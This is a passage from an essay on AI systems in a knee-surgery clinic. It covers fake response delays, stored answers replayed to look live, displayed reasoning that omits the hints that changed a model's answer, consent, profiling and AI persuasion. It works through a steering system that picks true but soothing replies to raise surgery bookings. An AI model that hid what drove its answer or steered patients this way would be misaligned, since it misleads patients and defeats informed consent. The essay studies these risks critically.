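| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

To rate thoughtfulness, participants said how far they agreed that the replies "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account". This is close to a judgement of responsiveness, and an arbitrary delay raised the rating. Participants also rated replies as slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The delay had no clear effect on ratings for clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on how many messages people sent. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 63 said it made little or no difference.

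The effect is modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, so one or two could have differed by chance. The result for thoughtfulness would narrowly remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this, but the result for usefulness would not. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended, which weakens the random assignment a little. Participants all used the same model but wrote their own messages, so they received different replies, although in NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, Tan describes a pause as making "the same response" feel more thoughtful.

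*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews older research, which found that people react to delay in conflicting ways. Studies from the 1960s onwards mostly treated waiting as a drawback, because it frustrated users and drove them away from slow websites. In 2004, Kruger and colleagues found that people rated a poem or painting more highly if they believed it had taken longer to make. Similarly, Buell and Norton found in 2011 that people valued a mock travel site more if they watched it search for fares than if it gave them identical results at once. The effect came from showing the search and did not depend on how many sites the service actually searched. But Efendić and colleagues found in 2020 that people trusted slow predictions from algorithms less, apparently because they thought predicting should be easy for a machine.

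Reactions may also depend on age. In *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, Wang and Lo found that younger adults preferred instant replies from a companion chatbot, while older adults preferred delayed ones. Knee patients are often older, but asking about surgery is very different from seeking companionship.

### A stored answer that looks live

Chen and colleagues also studied the use of stored answers on a real service, compar:IA. Visitors to this French government website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site kept recent answers to save money. When someone repeated a question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either requested a new answer or replayed a stored one.

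The programmers wanted replays to look live, so their code cut the stored text into about fifteen pieces and added short pauses "to mimic real streaming behavior", according to a code comment. A server fault cut the pauses short, so the median replay took 0.3 seconds, while the median new answer took 4.3 seconds. The researchers therefore had a natural experiment on what happens when a stored answer appears at once.

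Visitors strongly preferred text that they could watch appearing. 265 answers received clear votes both when the model was writing them and when the site replayed them all at once. The same words won 57% of those votes live and 29% replayed. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the identical text incorrect when it was replayed. They weren't told that the answer had been stored, and they may not have guessed.

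When busy servers slowed down live answers on the site, the slower answers did not do detectably better in the votes, so the previous result doesn't mean that a slower system seems wiser. The researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling reduced visitors' chance of asking a second question by 1.3 points from a base of 22%, mostly among the longest waits. The studies are consistent if people give credit for a short pause before the first word, or for watching text appear, but not for slowness in general. Nobody has yet varied the pause and the gradual appearance of text separately in one experiment.

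### Courtesy or feigned thought?

There are good reasons to slow a reply down. A doctor who already knows what to say may pause before giving bad news so that the patient can prepare. Models also write much faster than people read, so text can arrive too fast to follow. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which readers rated text highest when it appeared slightly faster than they could read it. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, five people, all with the 9-second delay, said they had used the wait to plan or reread their instructions.

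Making replayed answers look live on compar:IA might even have made the votes fairer, because voters penalized replays even though the words were the same. A clinic could similarly argue that its surgeon-approved paragraph deserves to be taken as seriously as anything a model writes on the spot, and that patients discount it when it arrives instantly.

A pause may work by misleading the patient. If they think the system spent nine seconds on their case, they may give its advice more weight when deciding about an operation. Tan and colleagues worry that this would affect novices most, since experts can better judge the content themselves. Longer waits were also followed by fewer second questions on compar:IA, so a patient who has to wait might never ask about blood thinners.

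Tan and colleagues suggest that designers might hold back a reply even when the model could answer sooner, and cover the wait with a message such as "analyzing your request…". But they also warn against "performative deliberation", meaning hesitation or slow pacing that simulates mental effort, and say that even small artificial waits could be risky in healthcare. To reconcile the two, they propose that a delay that comes from real computation may need little explanation, but designers who set the pace to influence how people interpret a reply should tell users or let them control the pace. By that standard, "analyzing your request…" is acceptable only while the system is still working, because it is false once the reply is finished.

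A useful test is whether the delay would still work if the patient knew the reason for it. Text that appears at a comfortable pace stays comfortable after the patient learns that software sets the speed, but a nine-second pause meant to look thoughtful loses its effect once the patient knows the answer was ready. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which half the readers would learn that software sets the pace. If the preference for unfolding text persisted, it would probably come from easier reading. If it weakened, that would mean people had been inferring effort.

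If a nine-second pause improves the patient's opinion of a reply, the clinic's system can also use that time to check the draft against the patient's actual question and medication list, which is better than leaving the pause empty. The patient's impression of what happened during the pause would then be roughly accurate.

### Reasoning on display

Many assistants show some of the model's reasoning before the answer. This text may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of how the system reached its conclusion, though a patient could easily take it as a faithful one. The answer also depends on everything else in the conversation, and the model doesn't have to mention each influence. Developers usually train models by rewarding good final answers, without directly rewarding accurate accounts of how the models reached them. A model can also lean towards an answer from the start and write reasoning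 that leads to it. Researchers can sometimes detect the eventual answer in the model's internal state before the reasoning begins.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested how often models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate candour. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

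The knee clinic's instruction to favour surgery could work like one of those hints. In its displayed reasoning, the system might compare pain, recovery time and bleeding risk, then recommend surgery without mentioning the instruction. Even if everything in that reasoning were true, the patient would have a false idea of why the system recommended surgery.

A prepared reply can give a false impression of when the reasoning behind it happened. When compar:IA replayed an answer from a reasoning model, it also replayed the stored reasoning in one block. A clinic that played such text back slowly would make the model appear to be deliberating live, when the reasoning had been produced earlier for someone else.

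Displayed reasoning still has some value for the patient. If it never mentions blood thinners, the patient has good reason to doubt the answer, though a mention is weaker evidence that the drugs affected the conclusion.

### What developers and the law ask for

Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to avoid even white lies, and to avoid creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude's reasoning should reflect what really drives its answer, and Claude should volunteer useful information unless other considerations outweigh this. A business that uses Claude can ask it to keep some matters confidential, but Claude should then decline to answer questions about them rather than lie.

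OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. The October 2025 version tells them not to make untrue statements intentionally, and not to withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. They should also be open about their own actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential". But a business can override these defaults with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the chatbot claims not to be sure, and OpenAI marks this as correct behaviour. OpenAI adds that misleading people in this way may break its rules for businesses. In August 2026, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI describes the whole document as partly a target and does not claim that its models already meet it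 perfectly.

These honesty provisions do not mention replies prepared in advance, so only their general terms apply. Introducing a stored paragraph with "I have just thought carefully about your question" would violate both companies' defaults. Sending a general answer while knowing it omits the patient's main risk would probably count as withholding information under OpenAI's defaults.

The bigger gap is that both documents govern what a model writes, while other software often creates the false impression. When a search finds a stored answer, the clinic's server may send it without running the language model. The website shows the typing dots and sets the length of the pause. Even a perfectly honest model can't prevent this, so the clinic and the company that built its system are responsible.

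Builders do have a legal duty, but a narrower one. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty. They are not binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, but are meant to guide the national authorities that enforce the duty.

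Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), explains that under the guidelines the notice has to be specific and appear where the interaction happens, so a notice in the terms and conditions or a vague reference to an "assistant" isn't enough. A clinic that calls its chatbot "your knee assistant" would therefore need to say more. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* adds that AI agents must disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This could help a patient who assumes the clinic's system works for them.

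Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose when an AI composed a reply, whether it guessed the question, or how long it thought. The clinic could put a clear "You are talking to an AI" notice above the chat, add a fake nine-second pause to every stored answer, and still meet this duty. Other rules, such as those on manipulation and consumer protection, might apply.

### Would a disclosure help?

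One could object that all this asks too much. Web servers and browsers often show people stored copies of pages, and nobody expects those copies to be labeled. A printed leaflet on knee surgery is also a prepared answer, and patients don't feel deceived when they learn that someone wrote it last year. On this view, people care whether the information is right, and when and how it was prepared is a technical detail.

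The comparison works well for silence about timing but less well for a reply in a conversation, because a leaflet doesn't imply that its writer considered a message from the reader. Readers know that a leaflet is written for everyone, so a patient on blood thinners will look for a section on medication or ask a nurse. In a chat, the same paragraph appears below the patient's question and looks like an answer to it.

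Some stored pages do show their age. For years, Google displayed the snapshot date above its cached copies. News articles carry dates, and medical leaflets often show when they were last reviewed. People need to know a page's age when the facts may have changed, though they don't need to know that it is a copy.

Labeling every prepared reply "prepared earlier" would therefore be a poor disclosure, because the label would not distinguish a draft written eight seconds ago from a paragraph written last spring. If a draft has passed an exact check, the label could also mislead the patient into thinking the system had ignored their words, and could make them distrust a good answer. The compar:IA results show how readily people mark down a text for the way it arrives, although nobody there tested a label.

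The clinic would do better to name the question that the stored answer addresses, as in "This is our standard answer to 'What are the risks?'" The patient could then see at once that the answer leaves out their medication. They would learn little from knowing when it was written. Not sending that answer at all would still be better.

A timestamp is useful if it gives the date when someone last checked the information, such as the day a surgeon last reviewed a paragraph on general risks or the day someone last checked a waiting time. A patient who reads "six weeks, as of 3 March" can see that the figure may have changed and ask again. The time when the model composed the sentence is irrelevant, and could mislead the patient if it made an old figure look recent.

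The clinic could also have the system answer truthfully when a patient asks, "Did you write that just for me?" This places no burden on people who don't care, and it resembles the "detailed audit trail upon request" that OpenAI suggests for a model's actions. But a language model doesn't automatically have access to whether its last reply came from storage. The conversation may look the same either way, and the model could produce a confident guess. The clinic would have to record the origin of each reply and give the model access to that record, because otherwise the system could truthfully answer only that it doesn't know.

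If the clinic explains how a reply was made only on request, it will inform only the patients who think to ask, and few will suspect that a fluent, relevant paragraph was written for a different question. The clinic should therefore volunteer anything that could change a patient's decision and give other details, such as the age of a checked draft, to those who ask. An instruction to recommend surgery to every undecided patient could change the decision, so the clinic should disclose it even if the system wrote the whole reply after reading the patient's question.

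## Consent to being predicted, and consent given in a prepared conversation

When a patient types a question to the knee clinic's system, the system may model the patient to predict their next question. It may also act before they ask, for instance by requesting their records from another hospital. At the end of the conversation, the patient may agree to surgery because of replies that the clinic prepared. Each of these needs its own permission, and a patient can grant one and refuse another. For example, a patient might want the operation but object to the system storing a profile of their worries.

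Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar confusion in their review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. "Consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the treatment, disclosure of the AI's part in the decision, or lawful use of personal data. A signature on a surgical consent form covers only the treatment.

### What consent requires

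The standard account of informed consent comes from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as requiring that patients be capable of making the decision (competence), receive the relevant information (disclosure), understand it, choose freely (voluntariness) and communicate their choice. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* gives a longer list that includes recommending a plan. So a system that recommends surgery doesn't invalidate the patient's consent just by recommending it.

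Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the patient hasn't understood everything the doctor ought to disclose. For example, a patient who forgets what an implant is made of can still consent to having it. But according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, patients must understand what they are authorising, even if they are competent and choose freely.

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as a communicative transaction in which one person sets aside certain rights or prohibitions for another in a limited way. Cutting open someone's knee is normally an assault. Consent allows a particular surgeon to perform a particular operation, but not to replace the other knee as well. Manson and O'Neill also argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always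 better. This favours short prepared texts, since a patient could easily miss the line about bleeding in a forty-page disclosure. But a short text has to contain what the particular patient needs, and its writer can't know what that is before the patient has said anything. *Dare we rethink informed consent?* makes the related point that patients have to make sense of information actively and personally, rather than passively receive it from doctors.

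A clinic can prepare much of the disclosure, but it is harder to prepare for how patients will understand it. Teach-back tests their understanding by asking them to explain the information in their own words, and somebody has to respond to what they get wrong. In one systematic review that Koliou and colleagues cite, all three spoken interventions that used teach-back or a test with feedback improved comprehension, as did 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. Koliou and colleagues say that a clinician must still judge the patient's competence and voluntariness after teach-back. The decision cannot be prepared because it has to come from the patient, and it may not be voluntary if the system uses its model of the patient to push them towards it.

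### A full answer that omits the patient's own risk

Suppose the clinic's prepared disclosure covers twenty complications in plain language. The patient reads all of it, passes a short quiz and signs the form. They are competent, nobody has pressured them, and they understood every sentence. But the disclosure doesn't mention blood thinners, which this patient takes, so it omits the one risk that sets them apart from most other patients.

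UK law once largely let doctors use their professional judgement to decide what to tell patients. Allen and colleagues explain that *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* changed this in 2015. Doctors must now talk with patients to find out which risks matter to them, given their circumstances and values, and standardised information is no longer enough. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which raised the risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth, and her obstetrician hadn't told her about that risk. A text adequate for most mothers would not have been enough for her, just as the clinic's text is not enough for someone on blood thinners.

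The clinic has failed in its duty to disclose. Whether the consent is also invalid depends on what the patient believes. If the doctor who prescribed the drug has already explained the bleeding risk, the patient may understand the operation well enough to authorise it. If the patient concluded from the clinic's silence that the drug makes no difference, they have agreed to a more dangerous operation than they think. UK courts would usually treat this as negligence rather than surgery without consent, but the patient has still lost the chance to weigh the most important risk.

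The clinic could avoid much of this by preparing questions as well as answers. "Do you take any regular medicines?" is easy to write in advance, and the reply shows which disclosure the patient needs. Allen and colleagues mention proposals for AI systems with built-in prompts that would ask patients what matters to them before they decide.

### What studies of AI in surgical consent have found

*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with patients about to have a knee replaced at a hospital in China. The trial enrolled 60 people in 2023, and the 55 who completed it were between 60 and 80 years old. In one group, a surgeon answered patients' questions in the usual way. In the other, the surgeon shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, an assistant typed it into GPT-4, and the surgeon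 checked and explained the answer.

| Average score | Surgeon with ChatGPT | Surgeon alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety on admission (0–21) | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| Anxiety after the consent conversation | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Anxiety five days after surgery | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| Satisfaction with education before surgery (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The ChatGPT group was less anxious and more satisfied, while pain and knee function hardly differed between the groups. Patients knew which group they were in, and the ChatGPT group had extra staff involved in the conversation, so novelty or attention could explain some of the difference. Gan and colleagues also say that the ChatGPT group understood their condition better, but they measured satisfaction and did not test understanding. Low anxiety is also an ambiguous sign, because a patient on blood thinners who never hears about the risk of bleeding may be calmer than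 one who does.

The assistants opened a new chat for every question so one answer wouldn't influence the next. A patient who mentioned blood thinners in one question and asked about risks in another would have received a general answer, unless the surgeon connected the two. The trial therefore tested a surgeon using an AI, which is much safer than a chatbot working alone.

Three surgeons who didn't know the source also rated GPT-4's answers to the ten most common questions, and gave every answer full marks for accuracy. Patients most often asked how long artificial joints last, when they would be able to walk, and what to watch out for afterwards. They also asked about infection, nerve damage and clots. None of the ten questions was about a medicine that the patient already took, so even perfect prepared answers to all ten wouldn't cover a patient's blood thinners.

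Allen and colleagues studied what the public thinks of consent obtained by an AI. They showed 376 people in the UK the same conversation about gallbladder surgery and told them the patient had spoken to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an app called Consent-GPT.

| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the consent was valid | 97.6% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Would be satisfied with the process | 96.8% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
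| Support for suing over a complication the patient knew about (median, 0–100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Support for suing over a complication nobody had mentioned | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most people accepted the AI's version as valid, but far fewer would have been satisfied with it, even though in the story the app was available for two weeks and the doctors talked to the patient for only ten minutes on the morning of surgery. Whether a risk was left out affected people's judgement much more than who left it out.

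The high validity ratings don't show that a standard disclosure would be good enough for the knee patient. GPT-4 wrote the conversation for a patient with no medical history and no medications, so it contained no mismatch for participants to notice. Earlier research cited by Allen and colleagues also suggests that lay people care more about whether someone is able to decide than about whether the decision is well informed.

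The rest of the evidence is thin. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies, only five of which put an AI into the process of obtaining consent. They found three randomised trials and had some concerns about bias in all of them. In one comparison, patients helped by an AI understood the risks better than those who only saw a doctor. In another, before vasectomies, the AI group scored 8.8 for understanding and the other group 6.7, but these scores were the clinicians' impressions. Simplifying a text can also do harm. Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a language model made consent documents for liver surgery easier to read, but reviewers gave the descriptions of risk lower marks.

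### Time to decide

Human doctors often give patients little time to discuss and consider consent. In a survey of 550 UK surgeons cited by Allen and colleagues, 49% finished their consent discussions in ten minutes or less, and patients commonly give consent on the morning of the operation. An AI could give patients more time if they can use it at home for weeks beforehand and return with new questions. Even before ChatGPT, users of a scripted consent chatbot liked being able to control the pace and depth of the conversation, according to *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*.

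A fast system can also shorten the time people spend thinking. When every answer comes immediately, a patient can go from a first question to a signature in one evening. Allen and colleagues mention a study in which patients completed the consent process 11 days sooner with AI support. That is a benefit if they would have spent those days waiting for an appointment, but a loss if they would have used them to think or talk to their family. Delaying each reply by nine seconds wouldn't restore that time.

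Some laws impose a longer wait, known as a cooling-off period. EU consumer law gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, although it excludes healthcare. French law requires 15 days between a surgeon's written quote and a cosmetic operation. A fixed period protects people without requiring proof that a particular person felt rushed. But it means more days in pain and would be wrong for urgent treatment. Knee replacements are rarely urgent, so the clinic could reasonably ask patients to wait two weeks before signing. If a patient learned about the bleeding risk on the thirteenth day, the clinic should offer more time, because the patient had been considering a different choice until then.

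A two-week wait also weakens the case for relying on prepared replies that no one has checked. Sending a stored answer may save 20 seconds, but that matters very little if the patient won't decide for two weeks. In that time, a surgeon can read the conversation, compare it with the patient's file and add what the system left out.

Interfaces can slow people down more usefully than a pause does. In an essay on "slow AI", Huang describes one that displays the assumptions and interpretations behind a model's answer as a tree of choices. Users can follow a different branch and see how the answer changes. Users felt more ownership of the final answer, though 20 minutes was often too short to explore one request fully. A simpler version would be enough for the clinic. A line such as "This answer assumes that you take no blood thinners" would show the patient what to correct, and would slow down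 only the patients whose decision depends on it.

### Why a forecast of "yes" is not a "yes"

A system that can guess a patient's next question might also guess whether they will agree to surgery. If its forecasts of "yes" were right 95% of the time and surgeons relied on them without asking anyone, 50 of every 1,000 patients predicted to agree would have an operation they would have refused. The other 950 would have the operation they would have chosen, but they wouldn't have given permission either. On Manson and O'Neill's account, consent is an act that lifts a prohibition, and predicting that a patient would consent doesn't lift it.

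The forecast also depends on what the patient hears before deciding. Someone may be very likely to agree after reading about infection and stiffness, but much less likely after learning about bleeding. If the system's forecast didn't account for the blood thinner, it predicted the patient's answer after a conversation that left out the bleeding risk.

The same reasoning applies to smaller actions, such as booking an operating slot or requesting records. Being able to undo an action limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't create permission. Patients don't have to approve every step, though. They could give general consent, such as telling the system to check their medication list whenever it affects an answer, and this is acceptable if they understand the limits of that consent. The system can also draft a form, provided that the patient makes the choices that matter. A pre-ticked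 box does not count as consent under European data protection law.

Forecasts are more useful when the patient can't decide. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue feeding her through a tube. In such cases, relatives usually try to choose as the patient would have chosen, which ethicists call substituted judgement. But when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, their guesses are only slightly better than chance.

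An earlier proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would estimate the woman's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that this ignores her reasons and values. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, a language model trained further on material such as her emails, medical records and past answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision. Predicting how she would want the decision made matters because some people might prefer to leave it to their family even if a computer predicts their wishes more accurately.

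Marchegiani (2026) raises a dilemma for this proposal in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the woman's messages contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family and doctors should read the messages themselves, with the date and context that training would remove. If they contain no such evidence, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani would use AI to search for relevant statements and show them word for word, and the family and doctors would interpret them.

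In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics that a predictor should be compared with relatives, who are often wrong, rather than with certainty. They cite an early prototype, built by a team that included two previous critics of the idea, that was up to 70.6% accurate. Its developers say this matches or exceeds typical estimates for relatives. Marchegiani's dilemma may also be too simple, since many weak hints could add up to useful evidence even if no single message settles the matter. But quotations are easier to check than a verdict in the patient's voice, so it seems better to start by searching for them.

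A forecast can therefore be the best evidence available if the patient can't decide, has left no clear instructions and can't recover in time to be asked. Even then, it only informs the people with authority to decide. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the model draft an advance directive while the person is still well, for the person to correct and approve. This would avoid much of the difficulty, because the forecast would be a prepared draft and the approval would be the person's own. The knee patient can speak for themselves, so the clinic doesn't need to forecast their consent.

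### Modelling people without telling them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example by predicting their health, interests or behaviour. Guessing a patient's next question from their file probably qualifies, even if the system deletes the guess a minute later. A clinic that does this must have a legal basis and an additional justification for using health data, and it must tell patients how it uses their data.

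The clinic could offer a justification other than consent by arguing that preparing answers is part of providing care. This is plausible for a medication list but less so for a permanent record of the patient's fears. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. That restriction could cover an automatic refusal of surgery, but it doesn't cover a guess about the next question.

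A notice in a privacy policy may satisfy the law without patients understanding what is happening. ProAct, the assistant that prepares material between messages, saves some of its notes to memory without alerting the user, who then has no chance to object. Its memory can also reveal a lot about the user. Hu and colleagues tested it on MemBench, which includes questions about a user's preferences and emotions that a model has to infer from past conversations. With a small language model, ProAct answered 84.3% of questions correctly from 10,000 tokens of history and 86.3% from 100,000. Hu and colleagues say that real deployments would need user controls, rate limits and continuing monitoring.

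Chen and colleagues, who developed the OnePred predictor, set stricter conditions because such systems could enable profiling or manipulation. They would limit next-query prediction to helping the user, with clear consent, a way to opt out and strict data governance. They also want safeguards against using the predictions for advertising or behavioural profiling. The restriction on purpose matters because the same prediction can serve different interests. A prediction that a patient is about to ask about pain relief helps the clinic answer, but it is also valuable to a company that sells painkillers.

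Some of Chen and colleagues' own data met a lower standard than clear consent. The private conversations in it came from a commercial chatbot whose users had accepted terms of service that allowed research on anonymised data. The difference is defensible because studying anonymised logs is less intrusive than modelling someone during a conversation. Still, "consent" can mean little when it only requires accepting terms of service.

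The knee clinic could easily offer a real opt-out. Patients who refused prediction would wait a few seconds longer for some replies and lose nothing else. In one sentence at the start of the chat, the clinic could ask patients separately whether it may guess their next question and whether it may keep a profile of them afterwards.

### Do good listeners need permission to predict?

One could object that this treats an ordinary part of conversation as a threat. The quiz players described earlier began planning their answers before the question ended. A good surgeon may notice a patient hesitate, guess that they are afraid of the anaesthetic, and bring it up gently. Nobody thinks the surgeon needs written permission to guess, and most patients would be grateful.

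The usual reply is that an AI differs from a surgeon in scale, memory and what each side can see. A surgeon guesses about one patient at a time, but the clinic's system guesses about every patient, so one mistaken assumption could affect thousands of people in the same way. That risk is a good reason to test the system carefully, but it doesn't show that any individual patient has been wronged.

Memory is a stronger reason for requiring consent. A surgeon will probably forget a wrong guess by the afternoon, but a system can keep it for years, and other people can find it or use it for purposes the patient never considered. Surgeons also keep notes, which is why they have duties of confidentiality and patients have rights to see their records. A stored guess about a patient's fears should come under the same rules.

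The patient also can't see the system's guesses. If the surgeon brings up the anaesthetic, the patient can say they are worried about bleeding instead, but they can't correct a guess that the system doesn't reveal. They usually know far less about the system and its instructions than it has recorded about them.

Asking someone a question gives them implied permission to think about what you might ask next. That permission seems enough if the system guesses a patient's next question to prepare an answer, then deletes the guess. Keeping a lasting profile requires the patient's explicit agreement. If the system does keep a guess, it should show it to the patient, for example by asking, "Are you worried about bleeding?" The patient can then say no, or explain that they take blood thinners.

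## Persuasion by an AI that models its interlocutor

A system that guesses a patient is worried about bleeding can prepare a clear account of the bleeding risk, or it can word its next reply so that the subject never comes up. Both uses need an interlocutor model, a representation of what this patient knows, wants and is likely to say, but they differ in what the system tries to maximise.

### One forecast, two aims

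Write c for the conversation so far, q for a message the patient might send next, and r for a reply. The interlocutor model supplies P(q | c), the chance of each message. For every likely q, a system that aims to inform prepares the reply r with the highest

A(r, q)

where A measures how well r answers that question for this patient. The forecast tells the system which questions to prepare for, but it has no influence on the answers. A patient who asks something improbable should get as good a reply as one who asks the obvious question, though perhaps a few seconds later.

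A system that aims to steer starts from a target T, such as the patient booking the operation. It sends the reply r with the highest

V(r) = Σ P(q | c, r) × max P(T | c, r, q, r′)

The sum is over the messages the patient might send after r, and the maximum is over the system's next replies, r′. The chance of each message now depends on r, so the system can raise V by changing what the patient asks. Whether r is true or complete matters only if it affects the chance of reaching T.

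Suppose the patient has asked about the risks for someone on blood thinners, and the system has two candidate replies. In the frank reply, it explains that the drugs make bleeding more likely and that the prescribing doctor must decide whether to pause them. In the soothing reply, it says that surgeons often operate on people who take blood thinners, then describes how much better most patients walk afterwards. Both replies are true. The patient will then ask either about managing without the operation or about booking it. If they ask about managing without it, the system can compare surgery fairly with physiotherapy or dwell on another year of pain. The figures below are invented.

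| First reply | Patient's next message | Chance of that message | Books after a fair second reply | Books after the most persuasive second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | "Could I manage without it?" | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Frank | "How do I book?" | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Soothing | "Could I manage without it?" | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Soothing | "How do I book?" | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The informing system sends the frank reply because it answers the question better. It also uses the forecast. There is a 60% chance that the patient will ask about alternatives, so the system prepares a fair comparison while the patient reads. Under this policy, 48% of patients book (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9).

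The steering system compares the two replies by where they lead:

V(frank) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60

V(soothing) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

The AI sends the soothing reply, and bookings rise from 48% to 82%. Only 12 of those 34 percentage points come from arguing harder when the patient hesitates. The other 22 come from choosing a first reply after which most patients never ask about alternatives, and someone reading the transcript would find nothing false in it.

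### Planning with a model of another mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built and tested a version of the steering rule that scores each reply by its predicted effect. They trained one model to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, a second model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike to offer much choice.

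Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, went further and gave a small model an explicit picture of its opponent. The persuader first lists objections that someone might raise against its position. A separate classifier then reads the conversation and estimates, on a five-level scale, how far the opponent agrees with each objection. The persuader receives both before it writes. In training, it earned a reward whenever its latest argument raised the opponent's agreement, S, which runs from 0 to 1:

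reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

Raising agreement from 0.2 to 0.3 scores 0.125, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.5. The formula therefore gives a higher score for the same increase when the person already mostly agrees. In a clinic, that person would be a patient who is leaning towards surgery but still has a doubt.

Averaged over three sets of topics and three opponents, the untrained model raised agreement by 11.8 points. Training increased this to 14.6 points without opponent modelling and 17.5 with it, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. For a second small model, the corresponding figures were 12.4 points untrained, 21.8 without opponent modelling and 24.4 with it. Opponent modelling added a little under three points for each model, and most of the second model's gain came from training without it. Against one unfamiliar opponent, the first model did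 slightly worse with opponent modelling than without it. Every opponent was a language model, which may accept arguments that a patient would resist.

Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour through beliefs and desires "theory of mind". *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use it to plan what to say. In the paper's game, a persuader must get a target to choose a particular proposal out of three. The target likes some of the proposals' effects, dislikes others, and lacks four of the nine relevant facts. The persuader wins by revealing the right two facts, but revealing everything makes the target choose a different proposal. In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and wants, and in the other it has to find out by asking.

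The target was a program that answered questions honestly and strictly followed its assigned preferences. When players could see the target's mental state, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and humans won 22%. When players had to ask about it, humans won 29% and o1-preview did not clearly beat chance. This suggested that models were poor at the planning needed to steer someone.

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), led to a different conclusion. Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the game with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with people. The table shows how often the persuader won.

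| Target | Target's knowledge and wishes | Human persuader | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Shown | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned preferences | Shown | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own preferences | Shown | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed whenever it had to ask questions. Against people, it averaged less than one question per game in the hidden version, but it gave out about twice as many facts as human persuaders did. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to find out. The 94% comes from only 18 games, o3's leads in the hidden version could be due to chance, and o3 is now an old model. Still, a system can evidently persuade people without being good at inferring what they think and want, so a poor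 score on a test of that skill is little reassurance.

The difference between the shown and hidden versions matters more for the clinic. A system that has the patient's file and a profile of their worries starts with much of the information about the patient's state of mind, as in the shown version, where o3 did best.

### Personal details or more facts?

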